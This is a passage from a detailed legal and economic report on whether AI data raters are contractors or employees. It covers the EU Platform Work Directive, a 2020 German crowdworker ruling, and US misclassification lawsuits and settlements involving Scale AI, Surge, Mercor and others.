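- the company provides it at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as a website or app
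- it does so at the request of a recipient
- organising paid work by individuals, online or in a particular place, is a necessary and essential part of the service
- it uses automated monitoring or automated decision-making systems

Online rating appears to fit the directive's definition, although public discussion of the directive is mostly about couriers and taxi drivers. The preamble discusses "microwork" platforms, which split work into small tasks that people do remotely on a computer, and gives tagging as an example. Preference labelling is very similar to tagging. A vendor that uses software to assign tasks and scores raters against gold items, which are tasks with known answers, would seem to meet all four requirements. The monitoring software that Mercor made Katya install is also the kind of system the definition describes.

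The directive applies to work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. It covers an American vendor's raters in Spain but not a Spanish vendor's raters in Kenya. Raters who work through a subcontractor must get the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly.

It is less clear whether a lab that engages its own raters is a platform. The directive's preamble mentions cases in which a platform is the recipient of its own service, which suggests that a lab running a rating site for its own models could be one. But the preamble only helps to interpret the directive, and a lab could argue that its service is a chatbot and that organising raters is not an essential part of that service. A lab that engages ten experts by email and has a member of staff read their work probably falls outside the definition, because no automated system monitors the experts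 or makes decisions about them.

### A presumption that depends on control

Article 5 presumes that a worker is an employee when there are "facts indicating direction and control". National law determines which facts count, with consideration for decisions by the EU's Court of Justice. In California, by contrast, the rater doesn't have to show any control.

A rater in Italy might work for a vendor that tracks her screen, checks her answers against gold items and offers her fewer tasks when her accuracy drops. She would cite these facts as signs of direction and control. If a court agrees, it presumes that she is an employee, and the vendor must prove that she is not one under the national definition. The vendor might show that she sets her own prices, sends other people to do the work and has many other clients. The vendor carries this burden because it knows how its algorithms manage people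 and she usually doesn't. Courts must also be able to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information.

The presumption applies only from 2 December 2026, even for contracts that began earlier. It does not cover tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state chooses to include them. Workers' representatives can start proceedings, and the authorities must do so if they think a platform may have misclassified someone.

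The third premise is stronger in the European Union than in California. A vendor that does not train, correct or rank its raters gives them fewer facts to trigger the presumption. But it would also have to give up a lot of automated management, because the directive requires courts to consider how a platform uses these systems, whatever the contract says. According to the preamble, a platform may also exercise control indirectly, through penalties and other pressure. A company with a few dozen raters might manage without such systems, but it is difficult to see how a vendor with thousands could distribute tasks and check accuracy by hand.

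National laws may differ on how much control a platform must exercise before employment is presumed. Luxembourg's proposed bill lists thirteen criteria, including setting pay and supervising performance, according to Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive*. Boot (2026), in *Draft legislative proposal for the Platform Work Act open for consultation*, describes a draft law, apparently the Dutch one, that would presume employment if at least two indicators of direction and supervision are present. EAKL's *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports that when Estonia was drafting its law, the delivery company Wolt complained that the text seemed to presume employment whenever platform work is paid. Wolt wanted to limit the presumption to work under a platform's management and control. The broader wording would make the law's starting presumption much closer to California's.

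The Netherlands has passed a separate law that bases the presumption on pay. According to Global Workplace Insider, a self-employed worker who earns less than €36 an hour can invoke it, and the hiring company must then show that there is no employment relationship. Loyens & Loeff's *The new legal presumption of employee status* dates the law to June 2026. A company could avoid this presumption by raising its rates, but not by withholding training.

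### Which member states have acted

Most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) counts four member states that met it, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect.

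A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The two lists differ on Lithuania, and both come from press or commentary. Member states must notify the European Commission of their laws, and its assessment could differ from both lists, particularly on whether a law they have passed is complete.

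*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had called on Germany's government to present a bill in time. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine member states that miss the deadline.

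Until an EU country passes a law implementing the directive, a rater there generally cannot invoke the new presumption of employment against a private company, because a directive binds the state. Judges should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. They may also find that a rater is an employee without relying on the directive, as Germany's Federal Labour Court did for a crowdworker in 2020 under ordinary German law.

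### Rules on automated management

The directive also limits how platforms can use software to manage people, and most of these rules protect genuine contractors as well as employees. A vendor therefore cannot avoid those rules by showing that its raters are genuine contractors.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a platform to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems it uses, what those systems monitor, and which main parameters affect decisions about them. The platform may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them while they are not offering or doing platform work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If the platform refuses to pay for a piece of work, it must give the worker written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks.

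Many vendors would have to change how they handle gold items. A vendor could still use them to check accuracy, but it could not let software close the account of a rater who fails too many. It would also have to explain how accuracy scores affect access to work, though the directive does not say it must reveal which tasks are gold items or what the right answers are. A rater who loses pay over a batch of labels would be entitled to know why, and a specific explanation would provide some of the corrective feedback that a vendor might otherwise withhold to protect the rater's contractor status.

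## Which ways of managing raters count as control

Even where control affects a rater's status, a vendor can manage its raters fairly actively by choosing practices that let them decide how to do the work.

Most practices for managing raters come in two versions, one that mostly concerns the result of the work and one that mostly concerns the method. The table sorts these versions by applying the IRS's distinctions to rating. No single practice determines whether a rater is a contractor or an employee.

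| Practice | Closer to control over the result | Closer to control over the method |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Checks skills that applicants already have | Follows a course in the company's own procedure |
| Written guideline | Defines what makes one response better than another | Lists the steps a rater must take, in order |
| Mandatory onboarding | Explains what the customer is buying | Drills raters until they all work the same way |
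| Calibration session | Settles what an unclear criterion means | Corrects how raters reason |
| Gold items | Measure accuracy, so that the company can reject bad batches | Pick out raters for retraining in procedure |
| Reviewer feedback | Identifies wrong labels | Explains how the rater should have worked |
| Time limit | Sets a date for delivering a batch | Allows a fixed number of minutes per task |
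| Screen monitoring | Confirms the hours on an invoice | Records how the rater works from minute to minute |
| Removal | Ends the contract over bad labels | Penalises raters for pausing or working slowly |

### Entry tests and onboarding

DataAnnotation, a vendor with more than 100,000 contractors, lets applicants take its Starter Assessment only once, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The general version takes about an hour, and versions for fields such as law or medicine take up to two. The assessments test critical thinking, clear writing, attention to detail and subject knowledge, according to the company's *How to Get Hired for Remote Data Annotation Jobs*. Applicants bring these skills with them, so the test is a way of choosing a contractor, much as a homeowner might ask to see a painter's earlier work. Mercor selects candidates using a 20-minute interview with an AI voice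 agent, which they can retake up to three times. For some roles it adds a written exercise in judging responses with a rubric, according to an investor's profile by Contrary Research.

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, requires them to pass modules before they can start on a project, according to its *Contributor Facing FAQs*. That help page is on a demonstration site and may not match the company's current rules. Software scores the assessments, and raters can't retake them. A project can also fill up while a rater is still working through its modules. Because the modules prepare raters for a particular project, they look more like training than selection.

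AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, mostly with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, did about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier over three months and 12 hours of unpaid training, some of it for a project that never happened. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that the skills taught in such training are mostly useless outside the project. That makes it harder for a vendor to present the training as a general qualification, though the vendor could still argue that it was only explaining what one customer wanted.

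Much of the public evidence on Mercor comes from *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that Longreads credits to Josh Dzieza. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* reprints long extracts in English, and the article about Katya on 凤凰网 is a Chinese translation. Mercor emailed Katya on a Sunday evening to offer her a second project, and told her to sign the contract and join an onboarding call 45 minutes later. Clients also hold briefings for genuine contractors, so one call is not much evidence of employment, but by choosing the hour Mercor gave her a small instruction about when to work.

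### Quality checks without much explanation

Vendors check their raters' work throughout a project. Outlier may permanently remove a rater from a project after a significant drop in accuracy or "numerous bad reviews". DataAnnotation warns that people can lose access to future projects for "subpar or problematic contributions". TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a job advertisement for freelancers, says that the company will run quality checks throughout the agreement. None of these documents mentions gold items by name, although Outlier's automatic scoring suggests that it has correct answers to compare with.

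These checks measure the finished work, and the IRS treats such checks as compatible with either employee or contractor status. Removing someone for inaccurate labels is also similar to a customer dropping a bad supplier. That comparison is weaker when the company removes people for how they work, and Outlier lists "repeated periods of inactivity while tasking" among its reasons for removal.

Outlier tells raters very little about their mistakes. It says on its help page that it can't tell them which parts of an assessment fell short, because that would compromise "the integrity of our assessment process". A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document for Outlier. The software flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't work out what the other was, and earned nothing when the time ran out. Legally, this is a fairly pure case of control over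 the result, since the platform rejected the work without explaining how to do it properly, which also left the teacher not knowing what the platform wanted.

Neither Outlier's help page nor DataAnnotation's describes calibration, in which raters judge the same items and compare their answers. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid raters to share task instructions with one another or discuss projects outside approved channels, but Outlier could still run calibration discussions itself. Workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch that they attended meetings, mostly unpaid, but its article does not specify whether they compared labels there.

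### Timers and screen monitoring

DataAnnotation supervises raters' time the least, judging by its own description. It tells raters they choose when to work, how much, and on which projects. DataAnnotation's *We connect human brilliance with artificial intelligence* describes a role "focused on output quality rather than hours logged", although the company advertises hourly pay.

Mercor's raters gave Dzieza a very different account. Chris, a television writer, worked under a program called Insightful, which recorded his working time to the second and monitored everything he did on the computer. If he typed nothing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time the software classed as unproductive. Managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly, so Chris began shortening his recorded time by switching the program off while he read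 the task instructions. On another project, the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A retail specialist on that project stopped the monitor and asked chatbots for help, which the vendors forbid.

Outlier uses a timer from the software company Hubstaff, and raters pause it even to go to the toilet. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that when a task ran over its limit, they could abandon it or carry on at a lower rate of pay. On some projects, they were paid nothing if they hadn't finished after the extra time.

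A time limit can simply set how much a client will pay for a task. A client who offers $150 for a report and doesn't care how long it takes has left the method to the contractor. A vendor that pays by the hour has more reason to check hours, and one that sells human judgement has to make sure that a chatbot didn't produce it. Dzieza reports that the vendors give both reasons for their monitoring. But a vendor that prompts raters after a few minutes without typing is also supervising them during the work, and doing it badly, since someone reading two long responses carefully may not type for several minutes.

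On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law over monitoring on Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to the account of the complaints in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Raters also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, Persona, and noyb objects that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation.

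Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

The complaints described in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) are about privacy, so they won't decide whether anyone is an employee. The same facts could still be evidence in an employment case, where Scale's point about consent would help it less, since a worker's agreement doesn't settle employment status. A recording of someone's mouse movements shows how that person works, which a buyer interested only in the label doesn't need to know. The identity checks suggest that the platform insists on one particular person, whereas a business can usually send someone else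 to do a job. The advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook that Rijo describes have little bearing on employment status, since advertising isn't a way of supervising workers.

This evidence fits poorly with the fourth premise of the argument, that companies limit their control over raters in order to keep them classified as contractors. Outlier does limit what it explains to raters. But it and Mercor reportedly monitor people closely as they work, and a company worried about classification would probably drop the timers and screen recording first, since they are evidence of control and do little to make raters agree with each other. Cost explains the pattern better, because feedback adds to the time a vendor pays for, while timers reduce it. DataAnnotation fits the premise more closely, as it wants people who can maintain quality "without direct supervision", but we can't tell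 from that phrase why the company prefers to work this way.

### When the product is a judgement

Timers and screen recordings are fairly easy to classify, but guidelines are much harder. A homeowner can check a painter's work by looking at the wall, but a preference label is just a choice between A and B, which doesn't show whether the rater applied the guideline, misread it or guessed. Rating is nearly all judgment, so a document about how to judge could be describing either the product or how the rater does the work.

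A lab would say that its guideline describes the product. A bank that hires a surveyor to value a house has to say whether it wants the market price or the cost of rebuilding, but it leaves the method to the surveyor. Similarly, "better" is too vague to be a specification until somebody defines it, and a guideline that puts accuracy above tone does so. A label that favours a charming but false response over a dull, accurate one is then defective. The rater still decides how to read the responses and what to look up.

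A rater's lawyer would answer that the lab fully specified the product when it asked for an A or a B. The rest of the guideline covers what the rater should notice, what to ignore and how to weigh one thing against another, which are the steps of the work itself. Surveyors also have their trade's own methods for arriving at a market price, while many raters have only the method in the guideline. In the Vermont case, the knitting pattern counted against the company even though it too described a finished product.

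One way to separate the easier cases, though not a legal test, is to ask whether the company would accept the same label from a rater who reached it another way. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Response A gives the right limit in one blunt line. Response B is warm and thorough but gives a dangerously high limit.

A rater told only to "pick the better answer" does what the lab asked by choosing whichever answer they prefer. The lab doesn't control the method and controls little of the result, so it gets the rater's own opinion. Anthropic wanted something close to this in 2022, when it let crowdworkers interpret its concepts for themselves. Such a short instruction is hardly evidence of control, but it doesn't make the rater a contractor, just as working unsupervised didn't make California's cucumber harvesters contractors.

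Now suppose a long guideline ranks accuracy first, completeness second and tone third, and treats any dangerous error as decisive. The correct label is A, and the lab would accept it whether the rater already knew the limit, looked it up or rang a pharmacist. This part of the guideline specifies the result. The guideline also specifies the method if it tells raters to search for every factual claim before reading on, score each response separately and write a justification before choosing. A ranking of criteria and a sequence of steps can both appear as numbered lists, but only the sequence sets the order in which raters work.

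The level of detail in a guideline also matters. If a guideline runs to dozens of pages and includes examples of nearly every situation, the rater may have almost nothing left to decide, and a court could reasonably compare it to a knitting pattern. Asking whether the rater could reach the required label another way is then less useful, because applying the guideline line by line may be the only reliable way to reach it.

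Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's work on tasks such as writing a financial memo or legal brief. A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a series of small questions, such as whether the memo states its assumptions. Because each answer is a separate result that the rater can reach in any way, a court could find that the rubric specifies results rather than controlling how the rater works. A rater's lawyer could object, citing *Borello*, that a business does not give up control by splitting the work into simple steps.

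If a guideline contains only criteria and the rater saw it before accepting the project, it is probably best understood as a specification of the result. It resembles the agreed quality standards that the 2021 federal wage rule did not count as control. This argument weakens each time a manager revises the guideline during the project.

**A weekly session that corrects a rater's reasoning.** Suppose the rater correctly chose A, but only because it was shorter. At the weekly session, a manager explains that length is irrelevant and that the rater should have checked the dose. Since the label was already correct, the manager is changing only how the rater works, which is control over the method on almost any view. The sessions also continue every week, and the IRS considers ongoing training of this kind even stronger evidence of employment. The company also decides when the rater must attend.

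The company has a good reason to hold the session, because it is also buying the next thousand labels and a rater who prefers short answers will get many of them wrong. But a customer that controls only results would wait for those labels and reject the bad ones, rather than teach the rater to avoid the mistake as an employer would.

Some corrections of a rater's reasoning are harder to classify as either control or quality control. Dzieza found people whose job was to write out every step that led them to an ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, to train a model. In that case the customer is buying the reasoning, so a vendor that sends back a flawed step is rejecting a flawed product. A vendor could also require a written reason with every preference label, so that more of its corrections looked like quality control. After the FedEx decision, a court might well ask whether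 anyone used those reasons for anything except supervising raters.

A session can also focus more on the result than on how raters reach it. If the customer decides that length should no longer count, the vendor has to tell raters, and an optional call where they can ask what the new criterion means is similar to a revised specification. A compulsory call that goes through each rater's thinking would be harder to defend.

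### The German crowdworker case

Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) drew a similar line for small tasks in *Arbeitnehmerstatus eines Crowdworkers* (2020). The company in the case checked how shops and petrol stations displayed branded products. It split its customers' orders into tiny jobs, such as photographing a shelf, and offered them through an app. The man who sued completed 2,978 of these jobs in 11 months, working about 20 hours a week and earning an average of about €1,750 a month. In April 2018 the company emailed him that it would offer him no more work and would delete his account. Two courts in Munich held that he was not an employee.

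The contract supported the company's claim that the worker was a contractor. He could turn down any job, the company did not have to offer him any, and the terms stated that he was not subject to instructions. He was also free to use his own staff, but the app's terms treated sharing an account as fraud, so in practice he had to do every job himself.

Once the worker accepted a job, he usually had two hours to finish it, and the app set out each step. The Federal Labour Court rejected the company's argument that these steps merely described the result its customers wanted. The work was simple and already left him little to decide, and the instructions removed nearly all of that discretion. He could take the photographs before or after asking the questions, which the court considered a minimal freedom.

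Under the German judgment, clients may instruct contractors about what to deliver. An employer's instructions concern the person and the procedure, and include guidance on how to do the work and on motivation. For simple work, a few requirements may be enough to take away a worker's freedom, even if the company writes them into the contract beforehand. Showing raters the whole guideline before they accept a project may therefore help a vendor less in Germany than it would under the American wage rule of 2021.

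The app also rewarded people for continuing. Each job earned the worker experience points, which raised his level. His level determined how many jobs he could hold at once, up to 15 at the level he reached. Each job paid very little, so to earn a reasonable hourly amount he had to combine several on one route, which required a high level. The court concluded that the company used this system to steer people into taking work regularly without ordering them to. A long relationship would not have been enough without such measures. The presiding judge, Heinrich Kiel, later called the app's design an essential element of the finding.

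The court held that he had been an employee until the company's formal notice took effect on 31 July 2019. He was entitled in principle to pay for the months after the company cut him off, but the court returned the question of the amount to the lower court in Munich, which had to establish the usual wage for such work. He could not simply claim his old fees, because a contractor's fee normally covers risks that an employee doesn't bear.

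Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, said the judgment decided only one individual case. The law professor Gregor Thüsing (2021), in *Der „gelenkte“ Arbeitnehmer*, thought the court had redefined what an employee is, with potentially explosive effects. Bitkom is right that the court weighed all the circumstances of one man's work, but the court's reasoning about incentives could apply to any platform that uses scores to decide who gets more work.

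A generalist rater is in much the same position if they compare chatbot responses for 20 hours a week, work under a timer and a step-by-step guideline, and use an account that nobody else may use. The comparison is weaker for more skilled work. The court said that simple work is more likely to involve personal dependence than higher-level work, and a lawyer deciding whether a legal brief is sound has far more discretion than someone photographing a shelf.

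Rating platforms' incentives also differ from those in the case. DataAnnotation opens more projects to raters based on the quality of their work, not the number of tasks they have completed. Outlier tells raters that ignoring a project won't reduce the number it offers them later. Raters may still feel pressure when work is scarce. At Mercor, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and Katya said that everyone on the channel dropped what they were doing and rushed to the work. A German court would have to decide whether the vendor had organised that pressure or the customer had too little work for everyone. Some raters do too little work for the judgment to help them much. An American student in Germany, for example, told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier offered tasks only once a week.

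The German company lost even though it held no training sessions and assigned no supervisors. The court relied on the written steps, the points system, the simplicity of the jobs and the duty to do them in person. If a vendor in Germany cancelled its weekly calibration call but kept its other controls, it would remove one piece of evidence, and its raters might still be employees.

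## The lawsuits against vendors and what they changed

Raters who sued vendors describe a great deal of control over their work. That counts against the fourth premise of the argument, that companies hold back on training and supervision to protect their raters' contractor status. But lawyers write the complaints, and they pick the facts that make their clients look most like employees. A vendor that left its raters alone would also be less likely to be sued, so the most cautious companies may never appear in court records.

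### Invisible Technologies and Scale AI

In November 2023 Jordan Crowley sued Invisible Technologies, a San Francisco company that supplies custom-trained AI, in San Francisco Superior Court. Crowley had worked there since May as an "Advanced AI Data Trainer", under a contract that described the trainers as independent contractors. *Crowley v. Invisible Technologies Inc* (Domb & Rauchwerger, 2023) alleged that Invisible had "complete control over the manner and means" of the work. The complaint claimed overtime, breaks, sick leave and expenses, and objected to a fee that trainers allegedly had to pay to collect their earnings. It also alleged that the trainers' work was part of Invisible's usual business, which under California's ABC test would make them employees even if Invisible had given them no instructions.

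On 10 December 2024, Steve McKinney, who had worked on Scale AI's Outlier platform until that June, filed a much larger case in the same court against Scale, the staffing company HireArt and several executives. The proposed class had an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 members in California, and potential damages were hundreds of millions of dollars, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

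McKinney alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used software that cut or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit. According to King & Siegel's account of the complaint, workers had no say over their tasks, rates or deadlines, had to use software that took periodic screenshots of their computers, and could be moved to lower-paying projects without notice. Gold (2024), in *Scale AI sued by former worker alleging unlawful business practices*, adds that Scale allegedly restricted breaks and outside research. Restricting research would be fairly clear control over method, since a buyer who only wanted accurate labels would want raters to look things up.

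The allegation about training is the hardest to reconcile with the fourth premise. McKinney said that Scale did not pay workers for reading project guidelines, asking for clarification or attending required training webinars. If that is true, Scale was making its raters train without pay, not withholding training to keep them looking like contractors.

The case also includes claims that workers got too little guidance. Glenn Danas, one of McKinney's lawyers, said in a statement on Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* that software recorded every keystroke while workers who had to view gruesome content had "no guidelines or support systems". McKinney also complained that Scale allowed too little time to write safety data, such as possible responses to questions about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024).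 These claims are compatible with the ones about control, because a vendor can watch raters closely and make them attend webinars without helping them much with a difficult task.

Scale declined to discuss the litigation, but told Gold it was committed to complying with all applicable laws and had clear processes for handling complaints. It said people on sensitive projects got advance notice, could opt out at any time and had access to wellness programmes. Lou Pechman, an employment lawyer in New York, told Gold that the facts in the complaint, assuming McKinney could prove them, "would establish an employee status under any standard", not just California's.

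Two more suits against Scale followed in January 2025. In one, a worker named Rogowicz made similar claims about pay. In the other, which was mainly about injury, contractors said Scale had made them write about traumatic scenarios without mental health support. McKinney's and Rogowicz's cases were both still in the pre-trial stage that May, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*.

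### A rater who was both a contractor and an employee

On 9 May 2025 Chloe Agape, a former Scale worker based in New York, sued Scale and HireArt in San Francisco. Her case is unusually informative because she had been both a contractor and an employee. She started as a contractor in November 2023, became a full-time hourly employee in March 2024, and moved to a salaried post that June. She said her work was similar in all three roles.

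If contractor law had been limiting Scale's control over her, Scale could have managed her more closely from March onwards, when it no longer had a contractor's status to protect. She did similar work throughout, which suggests that not much changed. But she could have received better training or more feedback on the same tasks after March, and we can't tell from Gazetteer SF's account of the suit whether she did.

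Agape also alleged that Scale's software counted her time at the computer but left out meetings and phone calls, and that Scale discouraged her from recording overtime. She said she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. If she is right, being an employee does not guarantee that a rater is paid for time spent discussing guidelines, although it gives the rater a much simpler legal claim to the money.

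Scale replied that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive", that its teams worked hard to pay people fairly, and that it would keep defending itself against inaccurate claims.

### What the $12.5 million settlement decided

McKinney's case settled before trial. The two sides agreed on a $12.5 million fund in mediation with a retired judge, and the Superior Court gave the settlement preliminary approval. Preliminary approval means a judge has found the settlement reasonable enough to put to the class members, who can object or opt out before a final hearing. King & Siegel's account ends there, so it is unclear whether the court gave final approval.

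The fund covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The first date is exactly four years before McKinney sued. California generally gives workers four years to bring a claim for unfair business practices and three for other wage claims, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*.

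Scale denied liability, and the court did not decide whether its raters were employees. The settlement sets no precedent that other raters can cite, and it does not require other vendors to change anything. Even a judgment for McKinney would not have bound other California trial courts.

King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, sees Scale's willingness to settle as a sign that conditions A and B of the ABC test would have been hard to meet. That is plausible, but companies also settle claims they expect to defeat, because a trial is expensive and losing a class action can be ruinous.

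The sum is small for a company that Meta's investment valued at more than $29 billion in June 2025. It comes to about $2.4 million for each year of the class period. If the class has 10,000 to 20,000 members, as McKinney's lawyers estimated, the average share is $625 to $1,250 before lawyers' fees, and less if more people joined after that estimate. At the pay Scale allegedly advertised, that is about 16 to 50 hours' work.

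A vendor would compare that with the cost of employing its raters. In the hypothetical week at the start of this report, a rater cost $284 more as an employee than as a contractor. The average share of the settlement would cover that difference for roughly two to four and a half weeks. That rater worked 50 hours, including training, and many real raters work far less, so the comparison makes the settlement look cheaper than it was. Scale also had to pay legal fees, and it could not have known in advance that the settlement would be so low. Still, these figures would give a vendor that thought only about money little reason to stop controlling its contractors.

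### The suits against Surge AI and Mercor

Clarkson Law Firm, which represented McKinney, sued Scale's competitor Surge AI on 20 May 2025. The annotators in the proposed class worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law. The lawyers alleged that Surge decided which projects annotators got, what they earned, which client they served and when the work was due. Surge also allegedly required unpaid time for training and learning each project, according to the firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*. These claims come only from the plaintiff's side, and DataAnnotation, which Surge reportedly runs, gives a nearly opposite description of the job, in which workers freely choose their hours and projects.

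In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the journalist Josh Dzieza summarises the complaint as alleging very tight control over how and when people worked, and no pay for the "copious training and testing" they had to complete before starting a project. Dzieza had found both problems throughout the industry two years earlier, so the alleged practices at Surge were not a single manager's lapse. Five months of publicity about McKinney's case had apparently not ended them, although much of the alleged conduct may predate that case.

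Clarkson's overview of its two cases gives no outcome for the one against Surge.

In *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and an employer's 7.65% share of payroll tax on that amount would be about $306,000 a day, or more than $110 million a year. The true figure would be lower, because some of the contractors probably work abroad or really do run their own businesses.

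Mercor responded by asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a court (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, June 2026). Companies often put arbitration clauses and class-action bans in their contracts, and federal law generally allows this. Each worker then has to bring a separate claim, which may be worth a few hundred dollars. The outcome is usually private and doesn't bind anyone else. If the judge grants Mercor's request, the court may never consider whether Mercor's raters are employees.

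Arbitration clauses matter more to the fourth premise than they might seem to, because a vendor can use them to lower the cost of misclassifying its raters without changing how it manages them. The law then affects how vendors manage raters less than the wording of the classification tests would suggest.

Mercor has also faced at least seven class actions over its handling of personal data, following a breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing its monitoring data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. These suits are not about classification, but they had a visible effect sooner than the classification suits did, because Meta paused its work with Mercor while Meta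 investigated the breach.

### The investigation that Washington dropped

The Department of Labor also investigated Scale's compliance with federal wage law. It opened the investigation in 2024, under President Biden, and closed it on 9 May 2025, the day Agape sued. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the closure to Reuters (*US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*, 2025). The investigation also covered HireArt and the freelancing site Upwork, which *The Department of Labor just dropped its investigation into Scale AI* describes as two of Scale's HR partners.

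The Department can close an investigation without finding that the company obeyed the law. It may have found nothing wrong, or it may have lost interest, since it stopped enforcing the 2024 contractor rule that same month. It also barred its wage investigators from seeking liquidated damages before a case goes to court, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Labor Rolls Back Biden-Era FLSA Practices* (2025). Those damages can double a company's bill for unpaid wages, so a vendor that settles with investigators now faces about half the previous maximum. Workers can still seek the full amount in their own lawsuits, unless they have to go to arbitration.

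Managing raters closely therefore became less risky for vendors under federal law in the spring of 2025, just as the number of lawsuits in California was growing.

### How vendors responded

Scale has reportedly stopped accepting gig workers who live in California, but this is much less certain than the settlement. The settlement's class period ends in February 2026, which does not confirm the report because that date may only be the cutoff the lawyers agreed on for old claims.

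If the report is right, leaving California was a sensible response to that state's law. Even if Scale had cancelled every webinar and switched off every timer, it would still have failed condition B, because it sells labelled data. Refusing Californians prevents new claims under that test without changing how Scale manages anyone else. An online platform can also leave a place quickly. Gold reports that earlier in 2024 Scale closed its Remotasks platform in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and elsewhere without warning its regular workers, but does not connect those closures with employment law. Leaving California wouldn't protect Scale from a claim in New York or Florida, and on Pechman's view such a claim could succeed.

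There is little sign that vendors responded by training or monitoring people less. The complaints by noyb about tracking on Outlier came months after the settlement's class period ended. They concern Europe and remain unproven, but they don't suggest that the company considers surveillance too legally risky. As far as is known, none of Scale, Surge or Mercor has announced that it will pay contractors for all their onboarding time, one of the plaintiffs' main demands.

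No AI lab or vendor appears to have said publicly that it limits training or feedback because of classification law. HireArt's mistaken claim about a ban on training comes closest, but it was about other companies. In their suits, McKinney and Agape both accuse HireArt itself, alongside Scale, of breaking labour law. HumanSignal's promise not to supervise workers shows that its lawyers had the classification tests in mind, but not that the company cancelled any training.

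The silence is not very strong evidence against this motive, because a company that had it would be foolish to announce it. A vendor that wrote "we would train these people properly if they were employees" would be admitting that the work needs training, and giving a plaintiff's lawyer good evidence that any misclassification was wilful. Internal emails could show whether a vendor had this motive, but they rarely become public when a case ends in settlement or arbitration.

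### Restraint or accepted risk

The evidence can support two readings. One is that the law restrains vendors, so they instruct their raters less than they otherwise would. The other is that vendors control their raters as much as they find useful, call them contractors anyway, and treat the occasional lawsuit as a cost of business.

The second reading fits the large vendors better. In separate suits, raters at Scale and Surge described compulsory training, and those at Scale also described screenshots and time limits. A company trying to look like a customer of independent businesses would not choose any of these. The allegations are unproven, but Outlier's own rules and the interviews by Dzieza and AlgorithmWatch make the general picture hard to dismiss. Scale settled for a sum it could easily afford and the federal government dropped the matter, so the costs also fit this reading.

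The first reading may still be true of smaller companies, or of a lab that contracts with experts directly and has a cautious legal department. A well-known lab could lose more than a few hundred dollars per person if it were found to have misclassified people. The first reading may also be true of some practices and not others. For example, a lawyer might have advised Outlier not to explain raters' mistakes, though Outlier gives a different reason, and a company would also want to save reviewers' time if its raters were employees.

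A better test would compare the hours of training and number of corrections that contractors and employees receive when they do the same rating work for the same vendor. If employees received much more of both, the law would be a plausible cause. Agape's work history is the closest thing to such a comparison so far, but one person's complaint is limited evidence.

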